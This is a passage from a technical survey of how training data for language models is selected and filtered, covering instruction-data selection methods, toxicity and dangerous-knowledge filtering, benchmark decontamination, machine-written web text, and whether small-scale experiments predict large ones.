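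Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with the GPT-4 of April 2023. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned by the team on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of data, because both models started from the same base.

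Smaller tests with a 7-billion-parameter model suggest why. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the average rating by 0.5 on a six-point scale. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform how-to titles. Adding more examples of the same kind seemed to help little.

However, preference ratings can be high even when answers are wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task. The task-specific models scored much higher on their task's benchmark. Yet on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the LIMA-style model won more preference comparisons despite getting many answers wrong.

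*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced hand selection with automatic grading, using ChatGPT to grade all 52,000 Alpaca examples and keeping the roughly 9,000 with the highest grades. LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better when fine-tuned on these examples than on the full set, but GPT-4 judged the responses, so this is again evidence about preferences.

Two 2025 papers, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues), tested small fine-tuning sets on problems with checkable answers. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long worked solutions and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. With 1,000 examples, the s1 model solved 50% of the problems, or 57% when the developers made it reason for longer. LIMO's model solved 57% after training on 817 examples.

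s1 chose its examples from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on the whole pool gave 53%, one more problem solved than with the chosen examples, while training on a random 1,000 gave 37%. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the gap between chosen and random examples is only four problems. The Qwen2.5 models had also been trained on a lot of mathematics, so a few examples of long, careful reasoning could bring out skills they already had.

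### How LESS chooses examples for a task

A developer who wants one particular skill can search a large instruction dataset for examples that teach it. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use gradients to estimate each example's effect on the target loss, as influence functions do, but without the Hessian. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each of four epochs. This uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, less than 2% as many.
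2. For each example in the pool and each saved copy, compute the change that the Adam optimizer would make to the LoRA parameters. Multiply this long list of numbers by a random matrix of 1s and −1s to compress it to 8,192 numbers. Such random projections roughly preserve the angles between lists.
3. Compress the gradients of a few target examples in the same way, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
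4. Score every example in the pool by its similarity to the targets, and fine-tune a fresh model on the top 5%.

The score of example $z$ is

$$\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\left(g_{ij},\, u_i(z)\right),$$

where $u_i(z)$ is the compressed change for saved copy $i$, $g_{ij}$ is the average target gradient for subtask $j$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in that epoch. Taking the maximum over subtasks lets an example qualify by helping with just one of them.

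Cosine similarity corrects a bias toward short answers. An answer's gradient is an average over its tokens, and averages over more tokens tend to be smaller. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0), a short answer has the change (4, 3) and a long one has (0.9, 0.1). The dot product with the target is 4 for the short answer and 0.9 for the long one. Cosine similarity compares only directions and gives 0.80 and 0.99, so the long answer ranks first.

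Xia and colleagues selected from about 270,000 examples and tested on MMLU, TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks). TydiQA needed only nine target examples, one for each language.

| Model | Test | Whole pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| | TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
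| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| | TydiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| | TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

Models trained on data selected by LESS beat those trained on randomly selected data every time, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat those trained on the whole pool in five of the nine comparisons. The Llama 2 models did better on MMLU and BBH when trained on the whole pool.

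The selected examples can look quite different from the target. For a Bengali question about a passage, methods based on word frequencies or the model's internal representations picked Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS instead picked an English example that also required finding an answer in a passage.

Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. LESS computes four gradients for every example in the pool, which takes about as much computation as training on the whole pool for four epochs, so it saves little or no computation for a single task. It saves computation when a developer reuses the stored gradients for many tasks, because each new selection then takes less than a minute.

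### Making LESS cheaper

*ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by calculating fewer gradients. It computes one gradient for every example and groups the examples by gradient similarity into 150 clusters. It then scores only 20% of the pool, concentrating on promising clusters.

The clusters' scores are unknown at the start, so the algorithm uses the first 5% of its scoring budget to sample all clusters in proportion to their size. After that, it always draws from the cluster whose average score plus standard deviation is highest. If one cluster's scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another's average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it draws from the second, which is more likely to contain a few excellent examples.

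Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5% of a pool of 408,000 examples. The average score across four tests was 32.5 with random selection, 36.3 with LESS, and 36.8 with ClusterUCB, a clustered version of LESS that scores only 20% of the pool. Scoring a random 20% and keeping the best examples gave 34.6, so clustering helped. ClusterUCB saves less computation than the 20% suggests, because it needs one gradient for every example in the pool plus four for each one it scores. That averages 1.8 gradients per example, compared with four for LESS.

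The gains also depend on the model and the task. With Qwen2.5-3B, LESS improved TydiQA by 2.3 points over random selection but lowered the score on HumanEval, the programming test, from 38.4 to 36.9. A drop that small is within the noise, but there is no sign that LESS helped with programming.

A developer can also compute the gradients with a much smaller model. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, selected examples for Llama 2 7B using two models with 135 million parameters each. Both matched or beat random selection on all five tasks, and sometimes beat LESS with the full-size model. Another small model, Pythia-160M, was no better than random on several tasks, so a developer needs to test the small model first.

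### Selecting from millions of examples

Researchers first tested most selection methods on pools of at most a few hundred thousand examples, while developers often have millions. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a pool of 5.8 million examples, built from the same sources as the Tülu 2 chatbot's training data. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two epochs on each selection, and averaged the scores.

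| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Embeddings from NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embeddings from GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not tested |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD is the model's loss on an answer given the question, divided by its loss on the answer alone. Like the perplexity methods, it did worse than random selection, and it did even worse with a larger pool. A larger pool contains more strange examples, so selecting by a flawed score can yield nothing else. LESS is missing from the last column because calculating gradients for 5.8 million examples would have taken more compute than the team had budgeted.

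The best method, RDS+, is also one of the simplest. It runs the model over each example and averages the last layer's internal representations, giving later tokens more weight. It then cycles through the target examples, selecting for each one the most similar example left in the pool. Xia and colleagues had tested an older version that used only the last token's representation, and it mostly did worse than random selection. A small change in how a method represents text can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether it works.

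RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 9.4 points, but about 6 of those points came from two tests, GSM8K and AlpacaEval (which uses a language model to compare chatbot answers). Gains on MMLU and BBH were only two or three points, and each RDS+ score comes from a single run.

Ivison and colleagues also selected a single set of 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, for all seven tests together. Selecting with RDS+ gave an average score of 50.9, within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool. Balanced random selection averaged 47.5, and Tülu 2's hand-built mixture averaged 49.5. The only other method that beat balanced random selection was GTR embeddings.

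Scoring the whole pool with RDS+ takes about as much computation as fine-tuning on a million examples of similar length for two epochs. Someone who needs only 10,000 examples could instead use that computation to train on many more random ones. The team estimates that RDS+ becomes worth the computation at around 326,000 selected examples.

Random selection is even harder to beat when the pool is carefully prepared. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, on subsets of the model's official set of 2 million examples. Each average covers four tests and five runs.

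| Training examples | Average |
|---|---|
| All 2 million | 83.25 |
| Random 3.5% | 82.58 |
| Longest answers, 3.5% | 74.24 |
| RDS+, 3.5% | 82.60 |
| Whitened representations, 3.5% | 83.96 |

Training on a random 70,000 examples came within 0.7 points of training on the full set, and RDS+ did no better than random selection. Whitening rescales the representations so that a few dominant directions no longer determine which examples count as similar. It did best, but Shu and colleagues tried two settings and reported the better one, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

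Nayak and colleagues help explain why these results conflict. They compared LESS, RDS+ and GTR embeddings with the same selection rule, choosing 500 to 10,000 examples for Llama 2 7B. LESS was the only one of the three for which examples measured as closer to the target reliably gave a lower loss on it. But a lower loss did not always mean better answers. Among the closest tenth of examples, GTR embeddings beat LESS on four of five tests despite a much higher loss.

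The advantage over random selection generally shrank as the number of selected examples grew. The ranking of methods also changed with the pool, and in some cases even the best selection left the model no better than it was before fine-tuning. LESS's rule of taking the highest-scoring examples overall did worse than taking the highest-scoring example for each target in turn, perhaps because the top examples overall can be relevant to only some of the targets.

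### Filtering without a target task

A general-purpose chatbot isn't built for a single task, so its developers usually filter for overall quality. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model, compares three versions of the same instruction dataset. A scoring model graded the examples on criteria such as educational value and sound reasoning.

| Test | Basic checks, 2.08M examples | Broad filter, 1.833M | Strict filter, 1.145M |
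|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MATH-500 | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| BBH | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MMLU | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
| Average | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The strict filter removed 45% of the examples and raised the average score by one point. The report concludes that quality matters more than volume, but the whole gain comes from BBH. Without BBH, the average is 69.6 for the largest set and 68.9 for the strictly filtered one. A safer conclusion is that nearly half the examples could be removed without lowering the average score, and that the filter helped some skills and hurt others.

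### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

Many developers follow fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version of this method, scores each attempt relative to the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail.

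This makes difficulty the natural way to choose problems. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Useful with 8 attempts | Useful with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 90% or 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% or 1% | 8% | 15% |

ZGCM-1's developers had the initial model attempt the problems and removed the ones it often solved. A problem's difficulty changes as the model improves, so during training they also replaced any problem on which every attempt got the same score.

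In the most extreme test of selection, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single mathematics problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025). The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on about 1,200 problems. But they later estimated that only 8.6 percentage points of this gain came from more than correcting the format of its answers.

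*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason for caution. It reports that rewarding answers at random raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out habits the model already had, such as writing its reasoning as computer code. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

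The Qwen models may also have been trained on the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, completed the rest word for word 55% of the time. These findings mean that a large gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen model is poor evidence that one problem is enough in general, though they do not rule out learning from one problem.

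### When a small set is enough

Small sets work best for teaching something that applies to almost every answer. Every example in LIMA demonstrates the same helpful style, so each pass trains the model on that style a thousand times. The LIMA model could hold a conversation without training on any dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at conversation. A small set can also be enough for a single skill that the model partly has, as in the mathematics results with Qwen2.5 or the TydiQA results with LESS.

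Facts are different because each one appears in only a few examples. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about people, places and other entities. The model learned new facts much more slowly than ones it already knew, and as it learned the new ones, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Continued pretraining on a larger body of text is therefore a better way to add knowledge.

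Behavior that must hold in many situations also needs training examples that cover a broad range of them. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implied.

A large set can also lack breadth if its examples are chosen for a narrow target. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B using prompts from Arena Hard, a chatbot test. The resulting model had the best AlpacaEval score in the comparison, 84.5, but averaged 67.3 over all seven tests, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. For selecting from the older Tülu 2 pool, the same prompts had worked almost as well as examples from the tests themselves. Developers of general-purpose models still use large sets. ZGCM-1's final fine-tuning set,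 for example, contained 4.9 million examples.

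## What does removing harmful text and test questions do to performance?

Developers also filter text for reasons other than raising benchmark scores. They may want a model that produces fewer insults, lacks dangerous knowledge or has not seen the test questions. In the experiments so far, removing toxic text lowered general scores slightly, while removing dangerous knowledge or test questions had little effect on them.

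### Toxic text

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides toxicity filters into lists of web addresses, lists of words, and classifiers. Address lists can remove pornographic sites but miss toxic text elsewhere. Word lists also remove pages that discuss a slur without using it as an insult. Classifiers are more accurate, but many are commercial products that outsiders cannot inspect.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how filtering with such a classifier affects performance. They scored each document in C4 from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API, which estimates whether readers would find a text profane, insulting or threatening. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the documents left after filtering at different thresholds, fine-tuned them, and tested them on question answering. Changes in performance are relative to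 a model trained on the full dataset.

| Documents removed | Share of data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The losses could come partly from having less text, though a smaller dataset does not always lower scores. A quality filter that kept 73% of the same dataset raised the average by 1.2%. Removing only the least toxic documents also improved results (last row), which suggests that some of the text the classifier labels toxic is useful.

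Books may explain some of this. In The Pile, another dataset in the experiments, books had the highest toxicity scores of any source but also high quality scores. Leaving them out reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

Stricter toxicity filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it, which matters for a model that moderates a forum. The filter in the last row produced the model that detected toxic text best. Quality filters improved question answering and toxicity detection but increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend preserving a model's ability to recognize toxic text in pretraining and reducing its toxic output later.

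### Can toxic text make a model easier to correct?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how toxic text in training data affects models. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

One method was steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. This meant finding the direction in which activations differ between toxic and harmless text, then pushing them toward the harmless side. If a model has seen little toxic text, this direction may overlap with those for unrelated concepts, so steering would disturb those concepts too. Training on more toxic text should give the model a more distinct representation of toxicity. In line with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more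 accurately from the activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text.

The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' output on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
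| Fine-tuning on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model at first but less toxic after every correction. The same pattern held on a second set of prompts. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general predictions more, raising its loss on web text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4 model. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the C4 model under medium steering. The 4chan model did better on both measures, with a loss of 2.65 and a toxicity of 16.3, compared with 2.72 and 28.3 for the C4 model.

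The finding weakens the case for removing every toxic page from the training data of a model that will get further training, but it does not mean that developers should stop filtering toxic text. Steering became less effective when more than 10% of the data came from 4chan, and the best share could differ for larger models. Li and colleagues also kept the amount of C4 text fixed, so the models with 4chan text trained on more tokens. A control with the same amount of extra harmless text would have separated the effect of the 4chan text from the effect of more training data.

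*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that removing negative descriptions of AI systems brought little benefit beyond that of adding positive ones.

### Dangerous knowledge

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so developers cannot rely on removable safeguards. They can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology knowledge relevant to weapons, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

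The filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was about 8.4% of pretraining documents. The strict version deletes every flagged document, while the milder one has a classifier review them and keeps those it judges harmless. On a labeled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of flagged documents were relevant. Building and running the milder version added less than 1% to the training compute.

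The first two result columns show scores on questions about the targeted knowledge. For the second column, the model does not see the answer options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The last column averages scores on MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

| Filter | Targeted, options shown | Targeted, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
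| Term list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Term list, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filters reduced models' accuracy on the targeted knowledge to about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden. The filtered models still did better than chance when the options were shown, perhaps because they could rule out implausible answers.

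General performance hardly changed. The apparent gains in the last two rows come almost entirely from LAMBADA. Without it, all four averages are between 58.3 and 59.2. The small drops in MMLU may be partly due to its questions on biology and virology.

The filtered models also remained less knowledgeable after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection if a model can search the web.

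The effect of filtering may be easier to undo in other kinds of models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences. Performance fell on viral proteins and changed little on most others, but fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest models.

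### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document because of one harmful paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead used a small classifier to label every token. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using about 20 tokens per parameter.

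The experiments tested two versions. In one, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model does not read it either. A history article with two sentences about surgery would therefore lose only those sentences.

At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed predictions of biology text less than document filtering. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly on biology and not noticeably on other subjects.

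Placeholders made the model easier to correct, which toxicity filtering did not. After training to refuse medical questions, the model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with placeholders only has to detect that medical words are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so a model has to learn which uses are toxic.

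### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model can keep much of a skill even after its developer removes training data about it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still solved 81% of tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous model, K3, solved 33.3%.

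The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but the rest of the training lowered it by much more. According to Kimi, Moonshot's website for its models, K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. If Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, the model kept whatever it had learned about hacking in K3's pretraining. Exploiting a flaw also takes general programming skill, which the further training improved. Facts about a narrow part of biology are probably easier than hacking skill to separate from everything else a model learns. Measuring how much the removal hurt general ability would require scores on ordinary coding tests for the version trained without the cuts.

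### Test questions

Benchmark questions circulate on the web, so a model's training data can include them and the model can memorize the answers. Decontamination removes the training text that contains them, usually by matching n-grams. For instance, a program can search the training text for every 13-word sequence in the test questions.

A 15-word question contains three 13-word runs (words 1 to 13, 2 to 14 and 3 to 15). All three include words 3 to 13, so an exact search for these runs misses the question if any one of those words is changed. It also misses translations and paraphrases. Searching for shorter runs finds more altered copies but also flags more text that wasn't copied from the test, such as a famous quotation that appears in both a question and a history page.

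The share of text removed is usually tiny. According to Held, the Marin team removed 13.66 billion tokens this way, 0.05% of its collection, even though it deleted whole documents.

Counts of contaminated documents from different projects are hard to compare. *FLUX* reports 243 in a search of about 60 billion tokens, or four per billion, and 117 of them matched MMLU. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports 841 per billion tokens in high-scoring FineWeb-Edu text, about 200 times as many. It counted any document that shared ten words in a row with a test example, while *FLUX* required a close match, and the two searched different text for different benchmarks. Rewriting the web pages with a language model did not raise the rate, which was 735 per billion tokens in the rewritten text.

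Removing text that overlaps with test questions does not seem to lower scores. The DCLM team trained 7-billion-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline with and without this text. The MMLU score was 51.8 with the overlaps and 52.7 without. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the result is evidence that copied questions do not explain the dataset's good results. The BETR experiments described earlier are consistent with this.

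Decontamination is still useful because leaks can be much worse in other training data, as with the Qwen model that could complete many MATH-500 questions word for word. Quality filters can also raise the share of leaked questions, so developers have reason to check for overlaps again after filtering. *Gaperon* tested this effect to explain why contamination had increased between the first and second generations of OLMo models.

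### Machine-generated web text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least connected websites and 11.6% on the most central ones.

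Such estimates depend on correcting for detector errors. If a share $p$ of pages contains AI text, and a detector flags a fraction $a$ of those pages and a fraction $b$ of the others, it flags a share

$$q = pa + (1-p)b.$$

For example, if $p = 24\%$, $a = 60\%$ and $b = 1\%$, the detector would flag only 15% of pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated these error rates separately for different kinds of pages.

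The Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots and used a single detector. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 35% did. Pew's overall figure may be lower partly because Pew missed some pages, and the other team also counted text that AI had only edited.

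There is much less evidence on whether removing these pages helps. Neither survey compared models trained with and without them. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) tests whether damage builds up over seven generations of a 124-million-parameter model, each trained on the previous generation's output mixed with 0% to 100% real text. The paper leaves open whether the patterns hold for larger models. The setup also differs from the web, where people choose what to publish and most pages still contain no AI text.

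There is little reason to delete a page only because a machine wrote it. Models trained on Nemotron-CC did well even though much of its text is synthetic. But that text was rewritten from real pages, while a website may publish unchecked machine-written text to attract search traffic. False statements are a particular concern because, as Mohri and colleagues argue, extra model capacity does not resolve contradictions.

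Existing quality filters may not remove machine-written pages. DCLM's classifier learned from examples of good text that included many machine-written answers, so it could favor text in that style. Dropping poorly connected websites would remove more machine-written text than human text, but selecting sites by their links did not improve results in the DCLM tests, which used pages from before 2023.

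Open Pangram, the main dedicated detector in both surveys, has about 3 billion parameters. By the earlier estimate, it would need about 3 GPU hours per million documents, ten times as many as FineWeb-Edu's scorer. A developer could first test whether it helps on a sample by training one model on the pages it accepts and another on an equal number of tokens drawn at random from the same crawl.

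## How large are the gains, and how reliable are the comparisons?

Between 2019 and 2025, better datasets seem to have made small pretraining runs about 12 times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026) estimated this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training models on combinations of recipes and datasets. For each year, they chose a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web dataset.

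Patel and Han compared models by their average accuracy on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that includes MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, because loss would have been a poor measure for models with different training data. They measured efficiency by finding the least training compute a newer dataset or recipe needed to match the 2019 score. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, changing only the dataset cut the compute 12.0-fold, and changing only the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens.

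Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once, at about $3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs. A formula that gives each recipe and each dataset a fixed effect on the score explained 88% of the variation, so a better dataset adds roughly the same number of benchmark points whichever recipe a developer uses.

However, changing both recipe and dataset saved only 1.57-fold in compute a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold saving that multiplying the separate savings would give. One possible reason is that newer recipes help less in small runs, and a model trained on 2025 data needs only a small run to match the 2019 score. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) calls such improvements scale-dependent, meaning that they help little or even do harm in small runs and help more as compute grows.

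Patel and Han doubt that data would still contribute the most in large runs. Large models can tolerate more low-quality text, and strict filters would force them to repeat data many times. Newer recipes also make large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, and small experiments cannot measure this benefit. The largest pretraining runs use about 50 million times as much compute as these experiments. The blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued, without experiments, that data was the main source of progress, but it also noted signs that architectures and optimizers were starting to contribute more.

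The datasets differ in their sources, text extraction and duplicate removal as well as their filtering, so the 12-fold gain is not due to filtering alone. Some of it may reflect a closer fit to the tests, since developers of recent datasets often chose filters by how well models trained on the filtered data scored on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Models trained on the Pile did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's research papers, code and legal documents help little with everyday English questions.

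### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Developers usually compare datasets with small models to save compute. In the DCLM testbed, Li and colleagues checked how well the results at three smaller scales matched those at 7 billion parameters:

| Parameters | Compute relative to the 7B run | Correlation with 7B results | Pairs ranked correctly (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412M | 1/285 | 0.838 | 82% |
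| 1.4B | 1/24 | 0.956 | 91% |
| 2.8B | 1/6 | 0.982 | 94% |

The last column converts the correlation $r$ into the chance that a small experiment picks the better of two random datasets. If scores at both scales follow a normal distribution, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.838 implies that nearly one pair of datasets in five is ranked in the wrong order. Errors are most likely between datasets of similar quality, such as those produced by two versions of one filter.

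Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often experiments on small models pick the wrong dataset for larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets, using 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. The datasets included C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and variants with different filters. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of the 300 pairs, with about 2% of the compute. Extrapolating from curves fitted to several model sizes was no more accurate for the same compute.

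How well small models predict the better dataset for a larger run depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC-Easy gave useful predictions with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run, while HellaSwag needed far more compute than ARC-Easy and BoolQ was almost useless. Programming tests were too hard for the small models, so their accuracy predicted almost nothing, but the probability they gave to the correct program predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time. Using probability instead of accuracy did not help with mathematics tests.

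A benchmark predicts well if scores differ widely between datasets and little between repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found this pattern across 465 models and 30 benchmarks, and also found that averaging scores from several checkpoints of one training run improves predictions. Loss is not always a good substitute for benchmark scores. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), loss on generic text correlates poorly with downstream performance.

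### When the ranking reverses

Changing the training settings can reverse the ranking of two datasets even when model size stays the same. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with a version filtered more strictly for repetitive text. With 125-million-parameter models, DCLM-Baseline gave better loss and benchmark scores at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

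To see how this can happen, consider a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. The change in held-out loss is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx -a\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}c\eta^2,$$

where $a$ measures how well the training text points the model toward lower loss, and $c$ measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has $a=3$ and $c=20$, and dataset B has $a=2$ and $c=4$. At $\eta=0.05$, A lowers the loss by 0.125 and B by 0.095. At $\eta=0.15$, A lowers it by 0.225 and B by 0.255, so B is now better.

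The team argues that a fair test should tune the settings separately for each dataset, as developers do before a large run. They did this for 23 datasets and target models of up to 1 billion parameters. Small models trained at the usual learning rates ranked the datasets poorly, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Relying on these rankings to choose a dataset could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. At learning rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlation rose above 0.92. The team recommends learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual for small-model tests.

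But a model trained at a very low learning rate learns little, so the test mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the held-out text. It could favor the wrong dataset if the held-out text is a poor match for the intended use. The experiments also used each text only once, so they do not show whether the method works when strict filters leave so little text that it must be repeated.

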